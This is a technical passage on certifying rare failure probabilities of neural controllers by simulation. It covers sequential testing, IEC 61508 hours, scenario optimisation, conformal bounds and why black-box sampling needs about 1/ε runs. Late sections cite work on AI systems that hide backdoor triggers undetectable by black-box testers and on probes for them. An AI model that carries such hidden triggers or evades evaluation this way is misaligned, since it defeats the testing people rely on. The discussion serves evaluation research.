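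The tester can reduce this margin by planning to run more trajectories and allowing some failures. Each plan below has a 5% chance of passing a controller whose p is exactly ε.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Passes if p = ε/2 | Passes if p = ε/10 | Margin for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/ε | 22% | 74% | 28 times better |
| 1 | 4.7/ε | 31% | 92% | 8.9 times |
| 2 | 6.3/ε | 39% | 97% | 5.7 times |
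| 5 | 10.5/ε | 57% | 99.9% | 3.3 times |
| 10 | 17.0/ε | 77% | over 99.9% | 2.4 times |
| 17 | 25.5/ε | 90% | over 99.9% | 2.0 times |

Allowing one failure takes 58% more runs but cuts the required margin below the target by a factor of three, which is usually worthwhile. Allowing more failures brings diminishing returns. A developer who expects the failure probability to be only half the target should plan for about 25/ε runs, more than eight times the usual 3/ε.

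The developer does not know p, so they need a rough estimate from earlier tests to choose a plan. If they use those earlier runs to set the length of the campaign, the runs cannot also count toward its N.

### Looking early and stopping when the result pleases

Each row of the table assumes that the tester fixes the number of runs and the number of allowed failures beforehand. Suppose instead that a tester plans three million landings, sees one failure, and extends the campaign to 4.7 million in the hope of seeing no more. A controller exactly at the target can then pass either with no failures in the first three million landings, which has a probability of 5%, or with one failure in those landings and none in the extension, which has a probability of 2.6%. Its chance of a false certificate is therefore 7.6%, compared with 5% if the tester had fixed either plan beforehand. If the tester is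 also willing to go on to 6.3 million after a second failure, the chance rises to 9.4%.

If a tester can keep adding runs without limit, a controller whose failure probability p equals the target is certain to pass eventually. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the law of the iterated logarithm in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. The gap between the observed failure rate and p shrinks as N grows, but measured in standard deviations it keeps reaching new extremes. Eventually the failure count is low enough that an ordinary 95% upper bound falls below p, and a tester who checks after every run can stop then.

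The mistake is common in published tools. Budde and colleagues found that only two of ten model checkers used a sound method when the software decides when to stop. Several recompute an ordinary interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This is unsound even with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact for a fixed N. Kueffner and colleagues found a related error in most earlier methods for Markov decision processes, which model systems that combine choices with chance. They concluded that the error invalidates those methods' proofs of correctness.

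A tester who wants to check the results early can divide β among the planned checks. With two checks and 2.5% for each, the controller passes if it has no failures after 3.7/ε runs, or at most one after 5.6/ε runs. The chance of a false certificate stays below 5%. A controller whose true failure probability is a tenth of the target ε passes in 90% of all campaigns, and in 69% of all campaigns it passes at the first check.

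Another method lets the tester check the result after every run. The tester picks a failure probability q that the developer believes the controller achieves, such as ε/10, and starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each pass multiplies the stake by (1 − q)/(1 − ε), which is slightly more than 1, and each failure multiplies it by q/ε, here one tenth. If p is ε or more, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/β is at most β. For 95% confidence, β is 0.05, so the tester can certify that p is below ε as soon as the stake reaches 20.

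With q = ε/10, that happens after about (3.3 + 2.6k)/ε runs, where k is the number of failures so far. Being able to check the results at any time therefore adds 11% to the number of runs needed when there are no failures. A controller with p = ε/10 always passes eventually, after 4.5/ε runs on average. If the developer expects p = ε/2 and sets q to that value, the minimum rises to 6.0/ε runs, and a controller with p = ε/2 passes after 19.5/ε runs on average. The fixed plan in the table takes 25.5/ε runs and still rejects such a controller one time in ten.

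This is a one-sided form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Budde and colleagues describe as efficient for deciding whether a probability is above or below a threshold. The usual form has a second limit at which the tester rejects the controller. Without this second limit, a campaign on a controller with p above q may never end. The tester can stop it at any point without issuing a certificate, and the guarantee still holds.

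Running a test like this for every candidate value of p, and discarding each value once its test rejects it, gives a confidence sequence. This is a series of upper bounds U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, one after each trajectory, such that

Pr( p ≤ U_n for every n ) ≥ 1 − β

An ordinary bound holds only for a sample size n chosen in advance, and *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes peeking at the data to choose the sample size as a well-known form of "p-hacking". *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) discusses the link between confidence sequences and sequential tests. Kueffner and colleagues implemented several confidence sequences, including one built from Clopper–Pearson intervals and others built from bets, and their tool needed about fifty times fewer samples on average than the previous best. It saved samples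 by learning the many transition probabilities of a decision process more efficiently. But no valid stopping rule can certify a single failure probability with fewer than ln(1/β)/ε failure-free runs, because a controller exactly at the target would then pass too often.

### The failure-free hours in IEC 61508

The same arithmetic appears in IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates. Annex D of Part 7 lists how many hours existing software should have run without failure to qualify for each level. Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce the list in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, and Ladkin (2015) gives his own version in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*.

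If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this to β gives T = ln(1/β)/λ. At 95% confidence the published hours are:

| Level | Permitted failures per hour | Hours in Annex D | Hours according to Ladkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁷ |
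| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ |

Both columns follow the formula, but Annex D divides by the lower edge of each band and Ladkin by the upper edge, so they differ by a factor of ten. The upper edge is enough to show that a function belongs in its band. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, by the chipmaker Analog Devices, suggests that Annex D is stricter because the software may be only one part of the safety function and so be allowed only a tenth of its failures. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6 throughout, except that Daniels and Tudor's copy has 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1. This must be a misprint for 4.6 × 10⁶, since higher confidence cannot require fewer hours. Analog Devices also notes that ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, requires only 70% confidence, which lowers the requirement from 3.0/λ to 1.2/λ.

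The numbers are correct, but both papers criticize how people use them. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) reports that many developers just enter the hours they have collected into the formula. The formula holds only if the conditions in the records exactly match those of the intended use and somebody noticed every failure. In one example, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation, but the software soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a jammer. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, a third edition of the standard's seventh part revises Annex D with new explanations and examples, and voting on it closed on 13 November 2026.

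Daniels and Tudor reject the assumption that software has the same probability of failure each time it runs. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter at every run and gives a wrong answer when the counter overflows on the 65,536th run. After 65,535 correct runs, the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, yet the next run is certain to fail.

Simulation avoids part of this problem, because the tester can reset the controller and draw fresh conditions before every trajectory, which keeps p constant within the test. Ladkin accepts the statistics for software that returns to a known starting state after each use, as some reactor protection systems do. But if the real landing controller keeps a counter, a stored estimate or a filled memory from one flight to the next, three million simulated landings that all start from a clean reset don't test the state it will be in after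 a year of service. The tester must either also draw that internal state at random from the values it takes in operation, or require the aircraft to reset the controller before each approach.

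## Scenario theory and the cost of fitting a safe set to the data

Counting failures works when the tester fixes the requirement before the first run. Often the tester also wants to derive part of the requirement from the runs, such as the corridor that landings stay inside or the set of starting states from which a controller is safe. The same data are then used to form the claim and to support it. A corridor drawn tightly around a million recorded landings contains all of them, whether or not it will contain the next one. Scenario theory gives the number of extra trajectories needed to compensate.

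### Solving for the sampled trajectories only

An engineer is testing a quadrotor with twelve state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and angular velocity. The engineer wants the smallest ellipsoid in this twelve-dimensional space that a new flight will stay inside with probability at least 1 − ε. If the ellipsoid contains no unsafe state, the failure probability p is at most ε. If someone later puts up a mast near the flight path, the engineer can reuse the ellipsoid by checking whether it includes any position the mast occupies, without repeating the flights.

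Nobody can solve that problem directly, because it involves the unknown distribution of flights. The scenario approach replaces it with a problem that involves only the N sampled trajectories z₁ to z_N:

minimize J(θ) subject to g(θ, zᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

Here θ is a list of d numbers the engineer can choose, J is the quantity to minimize (the volume), and g is positive if trajectory zᵢ violates the choice. In *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, Devonport and Arcak describe the ellipsoid as all states x with ‖Ax − b‖ ≤ 1, so θ contains the entries of a symmetric matrix A and a vector b.

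The theory requires independent samples and a convex problem, which roughly means that a blend of two acceptable choices is also acceptable. More precisely, *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) requires g to be convex in θ for every fixed trajectory, and assumes that the sampled problem always has exactly one solution. Neither condition restricts the flight itself. ‖Ax − b‖ is convex in A and b whatever path the neural network flew. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) points out that several convex constraints that must hold together form one convex constraint. "Every state of this flight lies in the ellipsoid" is therefore a single constraint, and N still counts trajectories rather than time steps.

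### The price of d parameters

In a convex problem with d variables, at most d of the N sampled trajectories, called the support samples, determine the solution. Removing any of the others leaves it unchanged, so at least N − d trajectories serve almost as a fresh test.

A crude argument turns this into a bound. Pick any d trajectories and solve the problem for them alone. If the solution's violation probability exceeds ε, the other N − d trajectories all satisfy it with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−d). There are C(N, d) ways to pick the d trajectories, so the chance of ending up with a bad solution is at most C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d). Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved a much sharper condition in 2008:

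Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

The left side is the same sum as in the Clopper–Pearson bound, so fitting d parameters takes as many runs as allowing d − 1 failures in a plain count. For some convex problems, the chance of a bad solution equals this sum, so no condition that requires fewer runs can hold for every convex problem.

With d = 1, only the first term remains, and the condition becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, the zero-failure bound. For example, the single parameter might be a limit on how far a flight strays from its path. The fitted limit is then the largest of the N observed deviations. It is too low only if all N flights fell below the level that a fraction ε of flights exceed, which has probability (1 − ε)^N.

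Many papers use a simpler condition that is sufficient but asks for more runs:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

For the quadrotor, the symmetric matrix A has 78 free entries and b has 12, so d = 90. An ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes needs only 24 parameters. The table gives the number of runs required for ε = 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence.

| What the engineer fits | d | Exact condition | Simple condition |
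|---|---|---|---|
| Only the size of an ellipsoid | 1 | 3.0 million | 8.0 million |
| Ellipsoid with axes along the coordinates | 24 | 33 million | 54 million |
| Any ellipsoid | 90 | 106 million | 186 million |

The crude argument would ask for 1.6 billion runs in the last row.

Devonport and Arcak tried the method on a powered leg brace that helps a seated person stand up in 3.5 seconds. The model has six state variables, and the user's body weight varies by 5%. They chose ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹ and used the simple condition with 1.58 in place of the 2. An ellipsoid in six dimensions has 27 parameters, so they needed N = 1,510 runs. They fitted ellipsoids at three instants, each with its own guarantee. In another 46,052 runs, between 99.3% and 99.8% of states fell inside, well above the guaranteed 95%. Simulating the first 1,510 runs took 76 minutes. At that speed, the 47 million runs that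 their formula requires for ε = 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence would take about four and a half years.

### Fitting on some runs and checking on others

The engineer can instead fit the ellipsoid to one batch of flights and then simulate three million fresh ones. If all of the fresh flights stay inside, the zero-failure bound applies, however the engineer arrived at the ellipsoid. This seems to require far fewer runs than the 106 million needed to account for fitting 90 parameters.

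A tightly fitted ellipsoid will probably fail the check. After fitting to N₀ runs, the violation probability can average as much as d/(N₀ + 1). With ten million runs, that average is nine times the target, and there would be about 27 violations in a check of three million runs. Even an ellipsoid fitted to 106 million runs might pass that check only 8% of the time, because its violation probability can be just below ε. To pass reliably, the engineer has to enlarge the ellipsoid beyond its fit to the first batch and guess by how much.

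The engineer can avoid guessing by keeping the shape from the first batch and using the three million fresh flights to set only the size, making the ellipsoid just large enough to contain them all. This is a scenario problem with d = 1, so three million runs are enough and there is no check to fail. But the most extreme flight now sets the size in every direction, and the ellipsoid may become so large that it touches the mast, in which case it gives no guarantee about hitting the mast.

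The better route depends mostly on d and on how loose a set the engineer can accept. Fitting three parameters to all the data takes 6.3 million runs, about the same as two separate batches of three million, and gives a tighter set. A very small β also favors using all the data together. At 95% confidence, 90 parameters take 35 times as many runs as one parameter, but at β = 10⁻⁹ they take only eight times as many. If there are many parameters and a looser set is acceptable, separate batches take fewer runs. The two routes can also be mixed. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) alternates between fitting and checking on fresh samples, and *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) combines the scenario bound with the result of a check.

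### Choosing from a list of controllers

The number of trajectories needed grows much more slowly if the tester chooses from a finite list of candidates. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2021), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, studied a kite that tows a boat and must never drop below 100 meters. They trained four neural networks to imitate a slower controller that plans ahead and aims to stay 0, 2, 4 or 6 meters above the limit, with a different margin for each network. They tested all four on the same N simulated 60-second flights.

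As with several planned checks, the tester divides β equally among the M candidates, so M enters the count only through a logarithm. Allowing k failed flights for each controller, it is enough to take

N ≥ (1/ε)( k + ln(M/β) + √(2k ln(M/β)) )

With ε = 0.02, β = 10⁻⁶, k = 3 and M = 4, this gives 1,388 flights. In order of increasing margin, the networks failed in 728, 8, 3 and 1 of these flights, so the last two passed. Karg and colleagues preferred the four-meter network because the kite pulled harder on the boat under its control.

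Testing a single controller would have taken 1,296 flights, so having three more candidates raised the number by 7%. Choosing among a million would have taken 2,176 flights. For the target failure probability of 10⁻⁶, at 95% confidence and with no failures observed, choosing among a million controllers takes 17 million runs, about as many as fitting eleven continuous parameters.

The tester must fix the list before drawing the flights. If a network is trained on those same flights, the list must include every network that the training could have produced. Karg and colleagues' networks have roughly 4,800 weights. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, the logarithm of the number of possible networks is above 100,000, and certifying one at 10⁻⁶ on its own training flights would take about a hundred billion flights. Karg and colleagues trained on other data and kept the 1,388 flights for validation,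 so the short list was enough.

### Outliers and conformal prediction

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, start with DeepReach, a neural network that scores each starting state by how safe the system would be from there. The safe set is all states that score above some level, and that level is the only parameter they fit. Because the score can be wrong, they draw states from the set, simulate a trajectory from each, and raise the level to the highest score among the states that failed. They repeat this with fresh samples until a whole batch passes.

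The procedure used ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, for which the simple condition requires 75,683 samples per batch and the exact condition about half as many. It took three or four rounds. Repeating the test until a batch passes can raise the error probability to 4β after four rounds, which is still negligible when β is 10⁻¹⁶.

In a problem with three cars that must avoid each other, the procedure removed 26% of the set that the network had marked as safe. Lin and Bansal then sampled a million states from the rest and found five failures, a violation rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. By an exact binomial calculation, the true rate is below about 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence. This bound is tighter than the one from the theorem that the validation run was meant to illustrate, although it holds at a lower confidence.

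If the batch must contain no failures, a few outliers can remove a large part of the set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow k failures. With one parameter, the condition is the same as in the Clopper–Pearson bound. For the three cars, a set with no failures among 3,684,118 samples was guaranteed to be 99.999% safe and had a volume of 0.56. Accepting 731 failures lowered the guarantee to 99.974% but raised the volume to 0.81. This helps little with certification at 10⁻⁶, because the larger set fails about 200 times as often as the target allows.

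Discarding samples costs more when d is larger, because the engineer can look for the samples whose removal helps most. Campi and Garatti's condition for k discarded samples is

C(k+d−1, k) × Σ (from i = 0 to k + d − 1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

The factor in front equals 1 when d = 1. For the 90-parameter ellipsoid, discarding ten flights raises the number of flights required from 106 million to about 200 million.

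The 2023 paper also connects scenario theory to split conformal prediction, a common way to put error bars on the output of machine learning models. The tester gives each of N runs a score, such as how far it left the allowed region, and uses one of the highest scores as a limit for the next run. Lin and Bansal prove that this is a scenario problem with one variable, the limit, in which the tester discards the k largest scores. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the probability that a new run stays within the limit follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution across repeated campaigns of N runs.

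Conformal papers often report only the average of this distribution, (N − k)/(N + 1). With nothing discarded, the average chance of exceeding the limit is 1/(N + 1), whereas the 95% bound is about 3/N. Getting the average below a given probability therefore takes about a third as many runs as getting the bound below it, because the average does not have to hold with confidence 1 − β.

Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, train a neural controller to steer a simulated car around obstacles to a target. After 1,000 runs without a violation, they certify that any future run will succeed "at 99.9% confidence". The 99.9% is a success probability averaged over test campaigns as well as future runs, which is easily confused with a confidence bound on the failure probability. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the upper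 bound on the failure probability at 95% confidence is 0.3%, three times the 0.1% that their figure implies.

### When the problem is not convex

Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so d no longer limits the number of samples that determine the result, but the tester can count those samples after training. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) does this for a network V that acts as a barrier certificate. V must be at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. At each step of a trajectory, V must also increase so little that it cannot get from the starting level to the unsafe level before the run ends. If V meets these conditions for every trajectory, the system is safe.

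The training algorithm keeps a list of the trajectories that changed the direction of training. Training on that list alone would produce the same network, so the list serves as the support samples. A formula then gives ε from N, β and the length of the list. A shorter list gives a smaller ε, but the tester learns the list's length only after training.

With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, Rickard and colleagues obtained an average ε of 0.044 for the safety certificate of a two-dimensional system. Certificates for reaching a goal, and for reaching it while avoiding an unsafe region, gave 0.026 and 0.035. Checking the trajectories directly against the requirement gave 0.011 in each case and took seconds, while training a certificate took hours. The difference was larger in an experiment where about 1.3% of trajectories were unsafe, with 0.038 from the direct check and 0.387 from the certificate. Counting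 failures is therefore the better choice for a tester who only wants a bound on p. The certificate justifies its looser bound and longer computation for someone who needs the function V itself, for example to design a controller.

Rickard and colleagues also compare their method with an earlier one that certifies safety for every trajectory, assuming a known limit on how sharply the training loss can change between neighboring states. For a two-dimensional motor, the earlier method needed 257,149 samples at 99% confidence. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension, and for a four-dimensional system even 10¹⁹ samples guaranteed a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰.

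*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem convex again by freezing every layer of the network except the last. The certificate's value depends linearly on the last layer's weights, so finding them is a linear program, and d counts only those weights and one other variable. With a million samples and β = 10⁻⁹, the method reached ε between 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ on systems with up to ten dimensions, in at most about 90 seconds.

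It was so fast because a computer only evaluates the certificate's inequalities at single sampled states, without simulating trajectories. This ε therefore bounds the share of states where the certificate may be invalid, not p, and one trajectory visits many states. If each of the 1,200 states in a landing were distributed like the samples, an ε of 10⁻⁴ would allow up to 12% of landings to pass through an invalid region. Kong and colleagues' guarantee for whole trajectories holds only if the inequalities are also true in that region.

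### The distance to one in a million

The published values of ε are mostly far above the target of 10⁻⁶.

| Study | Samples N | β | ε | Multiple of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devonport and Arcak | 1,510 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.05 | 50,000 |
| Rickard and colleagues | 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.026 to 0.044 | 26,000 to 44,000 |
| Karg and colleagues | 1,388 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | 20,000 |
| Lin and Bansal, 2022 | 75,683 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1,000 |
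| Xu and colleagues | 1,000 | none | 10⁻³ | 1,000 |
| Kong and colleagues | 1 million states | 10⁻⁹ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 56 to 130 |
| Lin and Bansal, 2023, no failures | 3,684,118 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10 |

Part of the gap between the certified bound and the target comes from the choice of β. The 3,684,118 clean samples in the last row certify 10⁻⁵ at a confidence very close to 1. At 95% confidence, the same samples would certify 8 × 10⁻⁷, which meets the target. However, this ε is a share of the starting states in the fitted set, so it bounds p only if the sampling matches the states that occur in operation.

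For the smaller studies, the main reason is that they used few runs, and β explains little. In some cases more runs would have been practical. Xu and colleagues needed about 0.025 seconds to simulate one trajectory of their car, so they could have simulated three million in less than a day.

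## Why black-box sampling cannot avoid large sample counts

On a simulator that needs a minute per run, three million runs take more than five years, and most of them are ordinary landings in ordinary weather. A short counting argument shows that choosing runs carefully, for example by spreading them evenly or using each result to pick the next run, barely reduces the number needed by itself.

### The hidden cell

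The random values in one landing, from the starting position to the last gust, form a long list of numbers. We can divide the set of all possible lists into 1/ε cells, each with nominal probability ε. A target of 10⁻⁶ gives a million cells.

Suppose first that the controller never fails. The tester chooses N runs by any method, sees them all pass, and certifies that p is at most ε.

Now suppose we pick one cell at random and replace the controller with one that fails everywhere in that cell and behaves identically elsewhere. The new controller's failure probability is ε. (Slightly larger cells would put it just above the target and barely change the arithmetic.) Until a run lands in the bad cell, the tester sees the same results as before and so makes the same choices. Those N choices fall in at most N cells, which include the bad cell with probability at most Nε. The tester therefore sees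 only passes and issues a false certificate with probability at least 1 − Nε.

A valid procedure may do this with probability at most β for each bad controller, and therefore at most β on average over the cells. So

1 − Nε ≤ β, which gives N ≥ (1 − β) ÷ ε

At 95% confidence, this minimum is 0.95/ε runs, or 950,000 for a target failure probability of 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling needs 3.0/ε, so choosing runs more carefully can alone reduce the number needed by at most a factor of about three. A tester who relied on 100,000 well-chosen landings would wrongly certify at least 90% of these controllers.

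Even the threefold reduction in runs disappears if the failures are scattered. If the space is instead divided into a trillion cells and a random millionth of them fail, each run in a new cell has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing, whatever the earlier results were. All N runs then pass with probability about (1 − ε)^N, as in plain sampling, so the tester again needs 3.0/ε runs. The tester can use only 0.95/ε runs if they know a grid of 1/ε cells and know that any failures fill a whole cell of it, because they can then check 95% of the cells once each.

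If a tester only wants to find a failure, the same knowledge halves the average number of runs, from 1/ε to about 0.5/ε. *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008) examines how much testers can gain from assumptions about the shape, size and orientation of failure regions, and finds that some existing methods come close to the maximum gain without them.

### Conditions of the proof

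The proof assumes that the tester always certifies a flawless controller. If it does so only with probability c, the bound drops to (c − β)/ε, which is 450,000 runs for c = 50%. The proof also assumes that the nominal distribution can be divided into small enough parts. If landing conditions came from a list of 1,000 equally likely cases, and the controller always responded the same way to a given case, 1,000 runs, one for each case, would determine p exactly.

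The most important condition is that a run reveals nothing about the cells it does not touch. This holds even if the tester records the whole flight path, because the controller with the bad cell produces the same flight paths as the flawless one in every run that misses that cell. The extra data helps only if the tester can rule out such a controller beforehand, or at least judge it improbable.

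Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a bound of this kind for AI systems that misbehave only on a hidden set of trigger inputs. A random function puts each input into the set with probability ε, so the chance that any of m tested inputs is a trigger is at most mε, however the tester chooses them. Srivastava applies this to estimates rather than certificates, showing that if triggers always cause failure and mε is at most 1/8, every method has an average error of at least 7ε/32 on some system. The construction also supports the stronger conclusion about scattered failures. Each new input is a trigger with probability ε regardless of earlier answers, so m different inputs all miss with probability (1 − ε)^m, although Srivastava uses only the mε bound.

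### Assumptions that reduce the number of runs

Any method that certifies a controller with far fewer than 1/ε runs must therefore assume something about where failures can occur. The table lists the common assumptions.

| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Smoothness: small changes in the disturbances change the outcome only slightly | A failure closely surrounded by comfortable passes |
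| Monotone failure region: worse disturbances never turn a failure into a pass | A landing that fails in a moderate gust but succeeds in a stronger one |
| Known tail shape: near misses become rarer along a known curve | A separate cause of failure that leaves no trace in ordinary runs |
| Good proposal distribution | Failures in places where the proposal rarely draws |
| Access to the network's internals | Unexpected outputs anywhere in a region that software has analyzed |
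| Prior belief | Nothing completely, but it makes controllers with hidden failures improbable |

Importance sampling draws runs from a proposal distribution chosen to produce more failures, then corrects the estimate for the change. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that, as p shrinks, the estimate can stay accurate relative to p only if Nq grows without limit, where q is the failure probability under the proposal. The method therefore saves runs only if q is much larger than p. In the hidden-cell example, the proposal has a total probability of 1 to divide among a million cells, so a randomly placed bad cell receives one millionth on average, however the proposal divides it.

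Access to the network's internals can help because software can analyze a whole cell of states at once. Katz and colleagues use a tool that computes every action the network could choose anywhere in a cell, then bound the failure probability by assuming the worst in each cell. After about ten days of computing on nine processor cores, they guaranteed a near-miss probability below 0.0605 for every encounter starting 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally. The guarantee covers all starting states in the model, which no finite number of black-box runs could do, but 0.0605 is far above 10⁻⁶. The method also depends on a model of how aircraft respond to advice, and it does not scale to networks that take images as input.

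Engineers can also change the controller so that the assumption becomes true. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. They rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the network. One execution then gives the command for a whole grid cell, and nobody needs to inspect the weights. Working backward from near misses, they proved that the rounded controller was safe if its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It assumed perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight, and it does not cover the original controller.

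Looking inside the network does not save runs if the inspection still handles one input at a time. Srivastava analyzes a probe that reads the network's internal state and flags trigger inputs. The number of samples that guarantees an error of at most e, with probability at least 1 − η, is

18 ÷ (γ²e²) × ln(12/η)

where γ measures the probe's accuracy and equals 1 for a perfect probe. For e = 10⁻⁶ and η = 0.05, even a perfect probe needs about 10¹⁴ samples by this formula. The derivation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is why the count grows with 1/e².

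### What black-box guarantees deliver

Without such assumptions, testers can still get sound guarantees, but for looser targets or narrower claims. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024) try to map all the inputs for which a network's output is safe. Their method, ε-ProVe, samples 3,500 points in a box of inputs. It accepts the box if all the points are safe, rejects it if all are unsafe, and otherwise splits it in half and repeats the process on each half. It stops splitting at a minimum box size, the ε in its name.

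| Network | Accepted boxes | Share of inputs in them | Safe share by another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with two inputs | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% (exact) |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% (a million samples) |
| ACAS Xu network 2.1 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% (a million samples) |
| ACAS Xu network 3.3 | 1 | 100% | 100% (a million samples) |

ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds on the small network, while the exact method took almost four hours. A separate verification tool confirmed that the last network in the table has no unsafe inputs in the tested region.

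With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of each accepted box is unsafe, but that limit is 5,000 times a target of 10⁻⁶. Reaching 10⁻⁶ in every box, with the same allowance for up to 10,000 boxes, would take 16 million samples per box, or almost 40 billion in total for ACAS Xu network 2.1. To bound only the unsafe share of all accepted boxes together, a tester can instead draw three million fresh points from them. Both calculations concern single decisions by the network, so neither bounds the failure probability of a trajectory.

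Marzari and colleagues also guarantee that the method finds much of the safe area, but only if that area is not too scattered. The limit on unsafe points in accepted boxes holds without that condition.

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, look for a set of states that a robot will almost never leave. They cover a candidate set with small boxes, start runs from randomly chosen box centers and discard states that lead to unsafe ones. If N runs then finish without an unsafe state, they call the set "almost safe" at level ε with confidence 1 − β, where N comes from the zero-failure formula. Unlike a single failure rate, the result shows where the robot is safe, but it needs as many runs as plain sampling. The guarantee also covers only the chance that one step from a random box center leaves the covered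 set, and a long trajectory takes many steps.

### How isolated real failures are

The hidden cell is a worst case. An engineer could reasonably object that the bound has little relevance to real systems, because nobody arranges an ordinary controller's failures so that the tester will miss them.

Studies of ordinary software support this objection. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that inputs causing failures tend to form contiguous regions, more often blocks or strips than isolated points. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) cites a study by Bishop in which most detected faults produced contiguous regions with sharp edges. Detected faults may be a biased sample, though, because testers find large regions more easily than small ones.

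Adaptive random testing exploits the clustering of failing inputs. In the original version, the tester draws several random candidates and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests. According to Huang and colleagues, the method works best with few input dimensions and a small number of compact failure regions. Otherwise it can do no better than random testing, or even do worse. A landing with fresh gusts at each of 1,200 steps has at least 1,200 input dimensions. All the simulations in their survey used failure rates above 10⁻⁶, so they provide little evidence about the lower rates that matter for certification.

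Neural controllers also show clustering. Katz and colleagues observe that control policies tend to choose the same action over large, continuous regions. They add that a region can look uniform on a plot when it isn't, because a plot shows only a finite number of points.

Srivastava shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can deliberately hide a failure in a system so that no efficient black-box tester can find it, but the holder of a secret key can trigger it at will. This matters if the builder does not trust everyone who trained or supplied the network.

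Failures can also be isolated by accident, as Bak and Tran found when they compared random simulation with their backward search. They simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude, drawing starting conditions uniformly from the system's operating range. About 1,700 ended in a near miss, and these clustered at extreme speeds. The controller's own aircraft averaged 133 feet per second, close to the minimum of 100, while the intruder averaged 998, against a maximum of 1,200. The controller's own aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in the simulated near misses, but the backward search found a near miss at 882.

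A tester who had noticed the cluster and simulated only speeds up to 452 would have found three times as many failures per run but missed that case. Another near miss had a cause unrelated to extreme speed. A few seconds before it, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different numbers as inputs to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the near miss. Such a failure could lie in a thin strip of otherwise harmless encounters.

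How much these isolated failures matter depends on the target failure probability. Since 150 million runs produced no failure above 452 feet per second, the scenario bound with one fitted parameter limits the combined probability of all such failures to 2 × 10⁻⁸ at 95% confidence. The observed failure rate was 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so for a target of 10⁻⁶ the builder should fix the slow-aircraft cluster and can tolerate the rest. For a target of 10⁻⁹, the isolated failures alone could have a probability twenty times the target, and showing by plain sampling that they don't exceed it would take three billion runs.

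## Importance sampling of failure trajectories

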